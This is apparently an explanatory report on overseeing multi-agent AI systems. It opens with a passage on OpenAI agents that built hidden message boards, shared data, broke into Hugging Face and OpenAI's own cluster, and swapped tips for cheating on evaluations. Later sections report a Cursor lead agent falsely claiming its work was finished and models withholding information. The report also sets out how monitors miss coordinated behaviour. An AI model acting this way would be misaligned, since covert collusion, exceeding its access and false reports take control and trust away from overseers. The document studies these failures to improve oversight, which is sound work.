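One explanation is that nobody was watching closely enough. OpenAI had programs that monitored agents' reasoning for misconduct, but did not run them on these evaluations. The company says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what the agents had done, so catching this incident is an easier test than catching an unfamiliar one.

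Missing monitors can't fully explain the slow response, because people received warnings without them. By June 27, a security tool had worked and responders had correctly identified the board, but the evaluation continued. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response, but it doesn't explain why the on-call staff thought it safe to continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticizes the technical report for including none of the OpenAI employees' reasoning. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the staff lacked information, authority or concern.

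The 93% figure is strong evidence that having an impossible task helps explain why agents went looking for help. But most agents with such tasks probably never joined the board. If OpenAI had spread 20,000 agents evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved one, compared with the 1,200 that joined. The length of the run also mattered, as OpenAI found that agents were more likely to use the board when they had a larger allowance for reasoning.

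Training may explain why the agents thought of working together. OpenAI trains its models to collaborate through an official tool. When it reviewed earlier training runs, it found rare cases in which agents without the tool had improvised other channels, and training had reinforced this behavior. During one run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply. The agents that rebuilt the board in July had also trained while the earlier board existed, which is consistent with how quickly they rebuilt it. However, OpenAI does not report comparing them with a similar model that lacked this training, so the size of any effect is unknown.

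The evidence closest to an experiment concerns the missing safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily agents broke into other systems during ExploitGym. Giving the agents ChatGPT's normal harness and instructions could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. The tasks and the models' training therefore did not make break-ins inevitable, though this test did not measure the use of message boards.

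These causes acted together, so asking for a single decisive step gives different answers under different definitions. An investigator who looks for the earliest error that someone could have corrected might choose the impossible tasks in May. One who looks for the last good chance to prevent the attack might choose the decision to resume the evaluations on July 7. The tasks and training probably explain best how the group formed, and poor escalation explains why it lasted after people had seen it. (The next section covers monitoring designs that could connect such sightings.)

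### What the outside investigation left out

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost all the transcripts were from July 7 or later. That period excluded the first boards in May and the July 19 break-in to OpenAI's own cluster. METR also did not examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the company investigated the incident, how training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

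METR's findings support the account of what the agents did in July, but the account of what staff knew and the explanations based on monitoring and training rest mainly on OpenAI's own statements. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's text, though METR says the text notes every removal that was important to the conclusions. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, call the limits of the investigation "terrifying".

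METR's remit also did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. In September, Fortune (2026) reported a separate case in which OpenAI's agents had used an outside wiki as a message board to share tips for cheating on evaluations. Closing the channel in one software service would not have prevented that case.

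## Monitoring the group as well as each agent

A monitor that checks each transcript separately would pass all three of the shop's agents. A *group-level monitor* looks for patterns across agents, such as two agents relying on different versions of a file, or forty agents making the same odd request on the same day. This is useful because agents that each behave as intended may still form a group that doesn't, as Bariach and Law argue in their essay *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (2026).

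### Joining the transcripts into one trace

Agents often keep separate records. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system of five agents that each log their own model calls and tool calls. To follow one request through the system, an engineer has to join the logs of every agent it reached. This would be easier if the agents included a request identifier in their messages.

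*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that adds such identifiers to existing groups. The tool uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, which records each timed operation as a *span*. In the paper's example, one agent plans a program and sends the plan to another, which writes the code. All the spans share a session number. The message also has its own number, which appears in both the span for sending it and the span for receiving it. If the sending span has no matching receiving span, that suggests the message hasn't arrived.

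A useful trace of a group needs at least:

- the same job identifier on every record, whichever agent produced it
- an identifier for each running agent and for the agent that started it, if any
- both ends of every message
- the full input to every model call
- the version of every file that an agent read or wrote.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, recommends giving every running copy of an agent its own identifier. Otherwise an investigator can't tell which of a hundred identical agents took a particular action.

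Full inputs can take up a lot of space because each one repeats the conversation so far. Of the 1.83 million tokens that a single agent read in the earlier 60-step example, only 60,000 were new. The harness can save each piece of new text once, as long as it also records anything it later cuts from the conversation. Seyedghorban and colleagues' tool can save a short preview of a message and a *hash*, a code calculated from the full text. Matching hashes confirm that the recipient got what the sender wrote, but nobody can recover the text from the hash.

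In the shop, the records of file versions reveal the fault:

| Time | Agent | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | B | Read the order file, last written by version 7 of the saving code |
| 13:05 | C | Read the order file, last written by version 7 |
| 14:00 | A | Replaced version 7 of the saving code with version 8 |
| 14:02 | A | Passed its tests |
| 14:20 | B | Passed its tests, using a sample file from version 7 |

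No line is wrong by itself, but B and C last read a file that version 7 of the saving code wrote, and version 8 has since replaced version 7. A program can compare the versions whenever the saving code changes and warn the owner that B and C may be out of date.

Recording which code wrote the order file limits the warnings to changes that could affect the file's format. Tracking only the file's versions would trigger warnings with every order, because each order changes the file. If the shop took 40 orders a day, B and C would each fall behind 40 times, and the owner would get 80 warnings, nearly all pointless.

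Standard tracing tools may miss information that matters for language-model agents. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists several examples, including the passages an agent retrieved, the items in its memory and the changes it made to outside systems. In an example from *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026), an agent uses an out-of-date memory at step 3, but this doesn't cause a failure until step 18. Ordinary trace spans don't record how old the memory was.

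The origin of a file can matter as much as its version. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which several agents were organizing an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude created an empty shared file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four agents spent four days searching for it, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. A record of who had created the file, and from what source, would have exposed the mistake.

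### Where to observe

A monitor can look inside each agent, at the stores and networks that agents share, or at statistics for the whole population:

| Problem | Inside each agent | At the shared store or network | In population statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent plans to break a rule | Often visible, if the agent writes down its reasoning | Visible only once it acts | Not visible |
| A and B assume different price formats | Not visible | Visible, if the log includes versions | Not visible |
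| Agents pass notes through an unofficial channel | One side of the exchange | Visible, if someone logs that channel | Visible only if many agents do it |
| Forty agents do something odd when ten would be normal | Not visible | Visible only if they all use the same store | Visible |

Looking inside an agent is the only way to learn its reasons, but a transcript is an incomplete record of what happened. Wong and Chen (2026) point out in *ExecWeave* that a command in a transcript doesn't prove that the computer ran it, and that a program the agent started may change files that don't appear in the transcript. An agent's written reasoning may also differ from the strategy it follows. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping a monitor's scores out of training, because training agents on those scores could teach them to evade the monitor.

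Some tools therefore observe the computer as well. *AgentSight* (2025) intercepts the encrypted traffic between an agent and its model and compares it with what the operating system is doing. When several agents share a computer, it can be hard to tell which one started a program. Wong and Chen's system links a command to a program only if exactly one program fits, because a wrong guess could attribute one agent's action to another. This rule can still fail if the right program is missing from the record, because the only one that seems to fit may then be the wrong one.

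The log of a shared store can reveal cooperation that nobody asked for. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave four agents short arithmetic tasks and a shared place to save notes. The prompts described this place as each agent's own workspace and didn't mention other agents. Two of the agents each needed a number that only the other could calculate.

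In one run with GPT-6 Astra, these two agents found the store empty and saved their own numbers, 34 and 39. Each then looked again, read an entry it hadn't written and submitted the correct product, 1,326. With a shared store, both agents got the right answer in 49 of 50 runs in one version of the experiment and 47 of 50 in another, separately built version. They never did with private stores.

The same log also records one agent reading another's work when the two were not cooperating. The other two agents were working on unrelated number sequences, but both saved their results under the name "eighth_term", so the second result replaced the first. When the first agent read the entry, it found 77 instead of its own 52, decided that 77 was wrong, and submitted 52. A store's log can show that information passed between agents, but not whether they used it or meant to share it. Abrahamsson and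 colleagues recommend giving each agent its own part of a store and logging what the agents do there.

An operator also has to know which channels to log. OpenAI's hidden group, for example, used a service for installing software.

### Counting unusual acts across a population

Suppose 10,000 agents work independently, and each has a 0.1% chance per day of doing something unusual but apparently harmless, such as looking up the address of the server it runs on. On average, 10 agents will do it each day. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical variation in that count, is √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 3.2, so on most days between 4 and 16 agents will do it.

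If 40 agents make an odd lookup on one day, the count is more than nine standard deviations above average. Independent agents would reach 40 by chance on fewer than one day in a trillion, so something has almost certainly changed. Yet each of the 40 transcripts contains only one odd lookup, like the ones made on any other day.

A small group can still go unnoticed because the count normally varies from day to day. Five agents acting together would raise it from about 10 to 15, and independent agents reach 15 or more on about 8% of days anyway. Lowering the alarm threshold catches smaller groups but causes more false alarms, especially if the monitor counts many kinds of act. An alarm set at 20 would go off by chance on only 0.35% of days for one kind of act, but a monitor that applied it to 1,000 equally rare kinds would average three or four false alarms a day.

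Agents built on the same model are not independent, even if they never communicate. They have similar habits and often the same instructions, so the same event can affect them all. When Abrahamsson and colleagues removed the words "check your workspace again before submitting" from the prompt, GPT-6 Astra agents read one another's entries in 1 of 50 runs, down from 50 of 50. An operator who edits one sentence of a shared prompt could change what thousands of agents do that day.

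Such shared causes make counts vary much more. Suppose the chance of a server lookup is 0.05% on most days. On one day in 20, a service that all the agents use fails, and the chance rises to 1.05% as agents look for the cause. The average is still 10 lookups a day, but the standard deviation is now about 22. The count reaches about 105 on days when the service fails, so an alarm set at 40 would go off about 18 times a year without any agent influencing another.

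In general, if any two of *N* agents have correlation ρ, the standard deviation is √(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) times what it would be if the agents were independent. In this example ρ is less than 0.005, which is far too small to notice in a pair of agents, but with 10,000 agents it makes the standard deviation seven times as large.

To tell shared causes from coordination, the operator could keep 1,000 of the agents strictly isolated. On a day when the service fails, about 10 of them will look up the server, when usually at most one does. Contact between agents can't explain that increase, because these agents are isolated. The operator could also check whether the agents behind a high count had read the same file. A hundred agents making the same mistake may need attention even if they didn't coordinate.

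### Measuring coordination directly

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether a group's behaviour contains more than its members' separate behaviour predicts. The method uses *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. If *V* is the group's result and *X*₁ to *Xₙ* are the agents' actions, one of Riedl's scores is

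*S* = *I*(*V* now; *V* next) − [*I*(*X*₁ now; *V* next) + … + *I*(*Xₙ* now; *V* next)].

The first term measures how well the group's present result predicts its next one. The terms in brackets measure how well each agent's present action alone predicts that next result. A positive score means that the group's present result contains information about its next one that the agents' actions don't contain separately.

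Suppose agents A and B each choose heads or tails in every round, and the group's result switches back and forth between two values. The score depends on what determines the result:

| What determines the result | Bits from the present result | Bits from A | Bits from B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B switch between heads and tails together | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A's choice alone, while B chooses at random | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
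| Whether the choices match; each agent's choices look random | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) call these kinds of information redundant, unique and synergistic. In the last row, the pattern appears only when the two transcripts are read together. The score has a weakness in cases like the first row. Identical agents provide only redundant information, so a thousand copies of one model could do the same harmful thing together and still score below zero.

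In Riedl's experiment, groups of ten agents played a guessing game. Each agent guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. After each round the agents learned only whether the total was too high or too low. They couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know the size of the group. If all ten agents guess the same number, the total is a multiple of ten, so to reach a target of 205 some would have to guess differently from the rest.

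Riedl ran 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents. In 200 groups the agents had only basic instructions, in another 200 they also had a personality, and in the last 200 they had a personality and an instruction to think about what the others might guess. Riedl then compared the scores with scores from shuffled data. One shuffle swapped guesses between agents in the same round, which removed any lasting roles. Another shifted the agents' guesses in time, which kept each agent's own pattern but broke its alignment with the others.

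Pooled across many groups, the scores were clearly higher than chance would produce, but they were much less useful for judging a single group. Only about 3.5% of groups had a significant result at the 5% level, which is no more than chance would produce. A second score, based on how well two agents' guesses jointly predict their next guesses, was significant in 32% of groups. If every group was coordinating, an operator using that score would have missed about two-thirds of them.

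The measures were better at comparing groups given different instructions. When Riedl measured how well three agents' combined guesses predicted the group's next result, only the groups told to think about the other agents scored clearly above zero. These groups were also the only ones to pass a stricter check that allowed for the behaviour of simple agents that never coordinate, but they didn't win significantly more often.

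These measures would be hard to use on working agents. Riedl tested them on only one task, where each action is a single number. An operator of coding agents would have to choose what to count, such as edits per hour, and might choose something irrelevant. Riedl and Rosas note that a full breakdown becomes impractical with six or more agents, so researchers mostly examine pairs or threes. Even then, 10,000 agents form about 50 million pairs. A high score also doesn't prove that there is a hidden channel, since Riedl's agents had only the public feedback to coordinate through.

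### What monitoring costs

Monitoring a computer closely can slow it down. In Wong and Chen's tests, their system increased running time by 62% to 409%, so a ten-minute job would take between 16 and 51 minutes. Their portable version checks the computer only at intervals, so it can miss a program that starts and ends between checks.

Storage is another expense. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argue that keeping and processing a record of every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive. Their example is a bank whose agents check new customers' identities and credit histories. They suggest recording less detail and monitoring risky work more closely, so that an agent that checks loan applications gets much more scrutiny than one that summarizes meetings.

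Running a light check on everything first can also save money. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic reduced the extra computing needed for one set of safety checks from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a more compute-intensive one only on the small share that looked risky. This works less well for faults between agents. In the shop, a light check of each transcript would find nothing suspicious, so the second check would never run.

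Random sampling has a similar problem. If an operator keeps each transcript with a probability of 10%, the chance of keeping all three of the shop's transcripts is 0.1%. Keeping every transcript from 10% of *jobs* takes about the same space and gives a complete trace of each chosen job.

Someone also has to review the alerts. Suppose 10 of 10,000 agents are misbehaving, and a monitor catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the well-behaved agents. It produces about 109 alerts, of which 9 are real. At 15 minutes each, reviewing all the alerts takes about 27 hours. Srikumar and Nguyen report that 71% of staff in cybersecurity monitoring centres experience burnout, and that staff regularly miss important alerts among the false ones.

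People who approve hundreds of actions may eventually do it out of habit. Reid and colleagues recommend capping each reviewer's workload and slowing or pausing low-priority agents when a reviewer reaches the cap. They also suggest planting known errors in the queue to measure how many the reviewers catch.

Language models can review far more than people can, but they also make errors. In *Explaining and interrupting collective misalignment in language model systems* (2026), model reviewers with full transcripts had to find messages that researchers had planted to push a group towards harmful behaviour. GPT-6 Astra identified exactly the right messages in 2,516 of 2,520 harmful conversations. Claude Fable 5.1 was right in all 1,779 it answered, but it refused the other 741, or 29%. Both models were much worse at predicting whether the agent went on to act, and among the harmful conversations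 alone, their predictions were little better than guessing.

Asking agents to watch their teammates can also backfire. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (2026) compared mild instructions, which asked agents to raise problems, with stronger ones, which asked them to name the teammate responsible and tell it what to change. The stronger instructions helped when the source of the trouble was hardest to find, but they made teams without a disruptive member do worse.

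A joined trace is a greater privacy risk than separate logs. In Srikumar and Nguyen's bank example, one agent might handle a customer's passport and another the same customer's debts, and the trace would link the two. They recommend deciding from the start what to record, who may read it and how long to keep it. Reid and colleagues suggest giving agents placeholders instead of real names and account numbers, which would also keep those details out of the trace.

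When agents from several companies work together, each company usually has only its own records. Suppose the 10,000 agents belong equally to ten companies, and each company's agents make 4 of the 40 unusual lookups. Each company would expect one a day, and independent agents would make four or more by chance on about 2% of days. No company would have much reason to worry, even though independent agents would almost never make 40 in total when only ten are expected.

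Reid and colleagues propose that companies in a shared system agree on common identities for agents, monitor the whole population together, and keep a log that nobody can secretly alter. Each company would sign the record of what its own agents did, which commits the company to that account but doesn't prove it is true.

### Limiting the size of groups

In *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, Davenport (2026) argues that governments should outlaw large swarms of agents. Davenport says people can keep track of only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten", and can't yet count on agents to monitor one another. The amount of work involved in review supports part of this argument. A person might read the transcripts of nine agents and consider all 36 pairs, but nobody could do that for 10,000 agents.

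However, the shop's fault arose with only three agents, so a small group still needs a good trace. A size limit is also hard to define. A thousand groups of ten could affect one another through the same software service, and OpenAI had intended the agents in its July incident to work alone, in effect as groups of one. A limit that covered everything sharing a store or service would be more effective, but it would restrict isolated agents whose unrelated work rarely needs comparing. It would also have ruled out the 10,000-agent group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem, even though a computer could check the final proof without anyone following every agent.

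Operators can also restrict what agents can do, for example by confining them to sandboxes. Srikumar and Nguyen support such restrictions but argue that they work only against failures someone has predicted, so operators still need monitoring.

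## Choosing what agents report, to whom and how often

An overseer can keep detailed records of a group without sending any of them to the agents. The agents still need some information from one another, but each message takes time to write and read, so designers must decide who reports to whom and when.

If ten agents can all message each other, they have 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 two-way links. If each talks only to a separate orchestrator, there are 10 links. With 100 agents, the numbers are 4,950 and 100. But the orchestrator then has to read every agent's messages, so if each agent sends 500 words an hour, it reads 5,000 words an hour from ten agents and 50,000 from a hundred.

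Reports also go out of date. Someone who checks an hourly report at a random moment finds it half an hour old on average. If agent A reports hourly to an orchestrator, and the orchestrator writes to agent B on a separate hourly schedule, A's news takes an hour on average to reach B, and sometimes nearly two. The orchestrator can avoid the second wait by writing to B as soon as A's report arrives.

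| Design | What it reveals | Delay | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular "still running" signals | Whether each agent's program is running | A few signals | A stuck agent looks healthy |
| Reports of surprises | News that an agent considers important | Seconds after the agent notices | The agent doesn't realize that others need the news |
| Scheduled synchronization | Whether the agents' work fits together | Half the interval on average | One slow agent holds up the rest |
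| Shared task board | Who has claimed which task | Until someone next reads it | Agents abandon claims or block each other |
| Planners with silent workers | The results of finished tasks | Until the worker finishes | A planner's mistake affects every worker below it |

### Signals, surprises and scheduled stops

When agents report only surprises, a crashed agent looks the same as one with no news. A regular "still running" signal, which engineers call a *heartbeat*, fixes this. The harness can send it and another program can read it, so it takes up no space in any model's context.

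Suppose each agent sends a signal every minute, and an alarm goes off after three missing signals in a row. The alarm then goes off an average of 2.5 minutes after a crash. An alarm after one missing signal would be faster but would often be false. If 1% of signals get lost at random, 1,000 agents would cause about 14,400 false alarms a day with that rule, compared with one or two a day when the alarm waits for three missing signals.

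A heartbeat shows that an agent is still running, but not whether it is making progress. An agent could repeat the same failed test all night without missing a heartbeat. The harness could include in each heartbeat the time since the agent last saved new work, though an agent can spend hours on some hard tasks before it has anything to save.

An agent can report a surprise within seconds, but only if it recognizes the surprise and chooses to share it. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested groups of agents that were told to maximize their joint revenue when sharing information cost nothing. OpenAI's o3 achieved 17% of the best possible result, while the weaker o3-mini achieved 50%. By automating one side of the communication, the researchers found that several capable models were withholding information. Small rewards for sharing helped these models, and explicit communication rules roughly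 doubled the results of models that were limited by competence.

When designers can foresee a type of surprise, having a program detect it is safer than relying on an agent to report it. In the shop, the program that compares file versions could warn B and C as well as the owner, even if A never thought to tell them.

At a *synchronization point*, every agent stops while the harness merges and tests their work. Then they all continue from the merged version. A test that ran the shop's three programs together on new orders would expose the mismatch between dollars and cents. This is also a good time to save a checkpoint, because no messages are in transit and no edits are unfinished.

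The drawback is that every agent has to wait for the slowest one. Suppose each agent's task normally takes one hour but has a 5% chance of taking three. With ten agents, the chance that at least one is slow is 40%, so a round lasts 1.8 hours on average. With 100 agents, the chance is 99.4% and a round lasts almost three hours on average, although the average task takes 1.1 hours.

Mieczkowski and colleagues measured these waits in their small programming projects. The median wait for the slowest teammate was 2.64 seconds per round when each agent had fixed tasks. It was 1.42 seconds when agents could choose their own tasks, because faster agents could pick up unfinished work. But choosing tasks created other delays. The median team that chose its own tasks ran at 0.88 times the speed of a single agent, compared with 1.36 times for teams with fixed tasks.

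### Sharing a task board

Agents that choose their own work usually need a task board, which can also record which tasks must come before others. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) notes that fixed assignments can't adapt when a task fails or a new dependency appears, but a board that changes during the run needs some way to stay consistent.

A *lock* lets only one agent change something at a time. Locks can create a lot of extra work. *Building sqlite with a small swarm* (Kyars, 2026) describes a few agents that wrote a database program in 154 saved changes, 84 of which only claimed, locked or released tasks.

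An agent that crashes while holding a lock can block all the other agents. Designers can make locks expire unless the holder renews them, but then if a working agent fails to renew its lock, another agent may start doing the same task.

### Cursor's move to planners and workers

Cursor, which sells an AI coding tool, has tried several of these designs on large projects. Wilson Lin of Cursor published three accounts of this work in 2026. Lin is describing his own company's product, so the successes he reports call for some caution, although he also reports many failures.

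Lin's January account, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, describes agents of equal status that coordinated through a shared file with a lock. Some held the lock too long or failed to release it, some crashed while holding it, and others changed the file without acquiring it. Even when the lock worked, 20 agents got about as much done as two or three agents that never had to wait.

Suppose an agent working alone finishes a task every 10 minutes and needs the lock for 4 of those minutes. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so a group can finish at most one task every 4 minutes. That is 2.5 times the speed of one agent, whether the group has 3 agents or 20.

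Cursor then let agents read the file freely but rejected any change based on an outdated version. This worked more reliably, but with nobody in charge, the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. The project went for long periods without progress.

Cursor next divided the agents into *planners*, which studied the code and created tasks, and *workers*, which carried them out without coordinating with one another. After each cycle, a *judge* decided whether to continue. Hundreds of agents used this system to build a web browser, writing over a million lines of code in about a week. According to an interview on Willison's weblog, the number of agents peaked at about 2,000. Some agents still ran far too long, and Cursor had to restart them periodically because they drifted from their goals or became too narrowly focused.

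*Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin's February account, describes further changes Cursor made. A version with a fixed plan had to wait for its slowest worker. Cursor then gave planning and supervision to one lead agent, which sometimes went to sleep, stopped starting workers or reported that it had finished when it had not. A heartbeat would not have revealed these failures. Lin attributes them to giving one agent too many jobs.

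In the design Cursor settled on, a top planner divides the project among lower planners, which can divide their parts again. Each worker has its own copy of the code, has no information about the larger system and sends its planner one report when it finishes. The report covers concerns and departures from the plan as well as results. Cursor removed the judge. It also removed an agent that checked and merged all the work, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it.

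By July, this design had shown new weaknesses. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, reports that planners unaware of each other sometimes built the same component in different ways. Others knew about each other and kept reversing each other's changes. Cursor made four main changes to how the agents coordinated:

- Planners record design decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision links to its document.
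- Each planner makes sure that no two of the parts it delegates involve the same decision.
- A neutral agent resolves merge conflicts, because workers tended to overwrite the other change or give up their own.
- Workers can flag a file that has grown too large. The system then blocks changes to it while another agent splits it up.

Cursor tested the old and new systems by having each rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual. The difference was greatest when both used the model Grok 4.5:

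| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 in about two hours | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the worst file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Separate code packages | 54 | 9 |

The old system saved changes about 70 times as fast, so a count of changes would have made it look more productive. Across four combinations of models, the new system passed 73–85% of a hidden set of tests after four hours, and the old one passed 11–77%. The new system eventually passed all the tests with every combination.

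Cursor changed many things at once, including how agents reviewed the code, so the results don't show how much the reporting rules contributed. Lin also compares the new system only with the old one, so it's unclear whether the group built a better database than a single agent would have. The design may not suit every model, since early trials with GPT-5.6 Sol went out of control and Cursor used GPT-5.5 instead.

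### What the scaling study measured

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made a more controlled comparison. They gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic six sets of tasks: web research, financial analysis, crafting items in the game Minecraft, office work, fixing software and using a command line. The prompts, tools and total computing budget stayed the same, but the arrangement of the agents varied:

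- *Independent* agents worked alone, and a program joined their outputs without comparing them.
- *Centralized* agents reported to an orchestrator, which checked and combined their work.
- *Decentralized* agents all debated with each other.
- *Hybrid* groups had an orchestrator and some direct messages between agents.

The averages below cover all 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement:

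| Arrangement | Success | Turns taken | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The *error amplification* figures, such as 17.2 for independent agents, estimate from the text of the transcripts how much extra work coordination failures caused. They can't be ratios of failure rates, because a single agent already failed 53% of the time. The success rates in the table imply that independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, and that the other groups failed about as often as a single agent. Kim and colleagues put their own task-level ratios at about 1.1 to 1.3.

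*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives a related limit on how often groups fail. If agents' errors are independent, a group of *n* agents fails at most *n* times as often as one agent, even when every agent's part has to succeed. For example, a group of four agents that each fail 1% of the time fails 3.9% of the time.

The best arrangement depended on the task. In financial analysis, agents could study news, company filings and operations separately, and centralized groups raised success from 35% to 63%. Crafting in Minecraft took a few steps that had to be done in order, and every kind of group did worse than a single agent. Success fell from 57% to between 17% and 35%. In one case, a single agent looked up a recipe, placed the materials and made the item. A centralized group assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, though only the crafting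 was necessary.

The study's most reliable finding is that extra agents rarely help when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The later journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, describes this as a practical rule for choosing how to arrange agents, not a universal law.

Kim and colleagues also report that success stops rising at about 0.39 messages per turn. This number isn't a good target for designers. The researchers' formula predicts 33% success for the hybrid groups, which sent 0.24 messages per turn, but those groups succeeded 45% of the time.

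Other researchers have tested whether groups still do better when a single agent gets the same budget. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents matched or beat groups on questions that required several steps of reasoning. Groups became competitive when the single agent could no longer use its context well. *PACE* (2026) summarizes similar work, including a comparison of 23 models in 5,500 runs, where debate often did no better than a majority vote among separate answers when both had the same budget.

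These studies are compatible with Cursor's results, because Cursor used far more tokens as it added agents. Kim and colleagues allowed an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, so ten agents would have had 480 each. Cursor used trillions of tokens on projects that would have taken a single agent far too long. The independent groups in the scaling study also had no verifier to pick out a correct answer, so their poor results don't apply to searches where a program can check for success.

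### When more messages do harm

Messages can spread errors as well as useful information. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of errors like that of a disease. In each round, an error passes along a link with probability β, and an agent that has the error corrects it with probability δ. If every agent has *d* partners, a new error spreads at first when β*d* is greater than δ. With β at 5% and δ at 20%, errors spread when agents have more than four partners. In a group of ten where all agents talk to each other, the number with the error grows by about 25% per round at first. If each agent has only two partners, the number falls by 10% per round.

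In that paper's experiments, errors quickly reached most of the group when a central agent relayed messages, and spread more slowly in decentralized groups. In the scaling study, however, centralized groups amplified errors less than any other kind of group. Both results can hold because an orchestrator can catch workers' errors but can also spread its own.

Suppose ten workers each independently have a 10% chance of producing a wrong result, so one result is wrong on average. An orchestrator catches and corrects 80% of these errors, but 5% of the time it gives all ten workers a wrong instruction. The average number of wrong results falls to 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.69. However, the chance that all ten are wrong rises from one in ten billion to about 5%. The orchestrator is worth having if the harm depends on the average number of errors, but not if the group must avoid failing completely.

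Agents that talk also lose some of their independence. If three agents each have a 70% chance of answering correctly, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time when they answer independently. If two of them copy the first, the vote is unanimous but right only 70% of the time.

Independent agents may also look in different places than coordinating agents do. When Anthropic compared the two approaches in a search for software flaws, each found flaws that the other missed, and only 12 turned up in both searches. The independent agents had fixed areas to search, while the coordinating agents chose their own and learned to specialize. Anthropic expects coordination to do better in the future.

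### When reading less helps

Too many messages can crowd out an agent's own work. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested debating groups in which every agent read everyone else's work. On web research, going from 2 agents to 16 raised the number of tokens processed per question from 5.6 million to 48.5 million, but accuracy stayed between 28% and 32%.

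Their alternative, ScaleMAS, is a shared store that limits how much agents read. An agent publishes a finding with references to the earlier findings it used. Other agents search the store, and each search returns only a few results, ranked by how well they match the search and how often other agents have cited them. With the same small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 16 agents reached 65.3% on web research.

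To find out whether this was due to communication or just to running more agents, Qi and colleagues removed parts of the system from groups of four:

| Task | Shared store | Private stores | No store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 55.1% | 46.8% | 38.0% |
| Proofs in algebra | 42.0% | 38.0% | 36.0% |
| Fixing software | 80.0% | 71.6% | 68.0% |
| Finding contradictions in documents | 10.0% | 6.6% | 8.1% |

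Sharing therefore helped on all four tasks, but on three of them part of the benefit came just from each agent having a place to keep notes.

Accuracy depended on how the system chose which findings to show. With eight agents, ranking by text match alone reduced accuracy on web research from 60.0% to 40.8%, and on finding contradictions from 23.1% to 9.7%. Showing matching findings in random order worked about as well as ranking them by text match. Reading fewer messages is therefore not enough. Cutting messages helps when agents would otherwise have too much to read and the system is good at identifying the useful findings.

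In these tests, findings that named a document containing real evidence got about twice as many citations from other agents as findings that named other documents. But ranking findings by citations could also promote a mistake, because each agent that cites it makes others more likely to see it.

The store also worked well when agents failed. A group with one agent that always failed did about as well as its working members alone, because no other agent was waiting for it. The score of a rival system with a central coordinator fell by more than half when each agent had a 20% chance of missing any given step.

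### Which designs help the overseer

A design can improve the agents' work without making the group easier to oversee. Cursor's tree of planners keeps each agent from having too much to read, but it also filters what reaches the top. Suppose 1,000 workers report to 100 planners, which report to 10 higher planners, which report to one at the top. If each of the three reports between a worker and the top planner includes an important detail 80% of the time, the detail reaches the top planner only 51% of the time, and an overseer who reads only the top planner's reports misses about half of such details.

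Silent workers are also hard to steer. In Cursor's design, workers get no messages from planners or other workers during a task, so a correction through the planner has to wait until the next task. Shorter tasks allow faster corrections and more frequent reports, but they require more planning and handoffs. The tree at least makes responsibility clear, because an investigator can see which planner assigned each piece of work.

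The overseer can get around the filtering by reading logs, which add nothing to the agents' context. Cursor recorded every message, action and command output with a timestamp. By searching these records with its own AI tool, Cursor found that many agents were running the same command to undo changes at the same time and interfering with each other. The references in ScaleMAS also let an overseer trace an answer through the findings behind it, even though the agents never see who wrote a finding.

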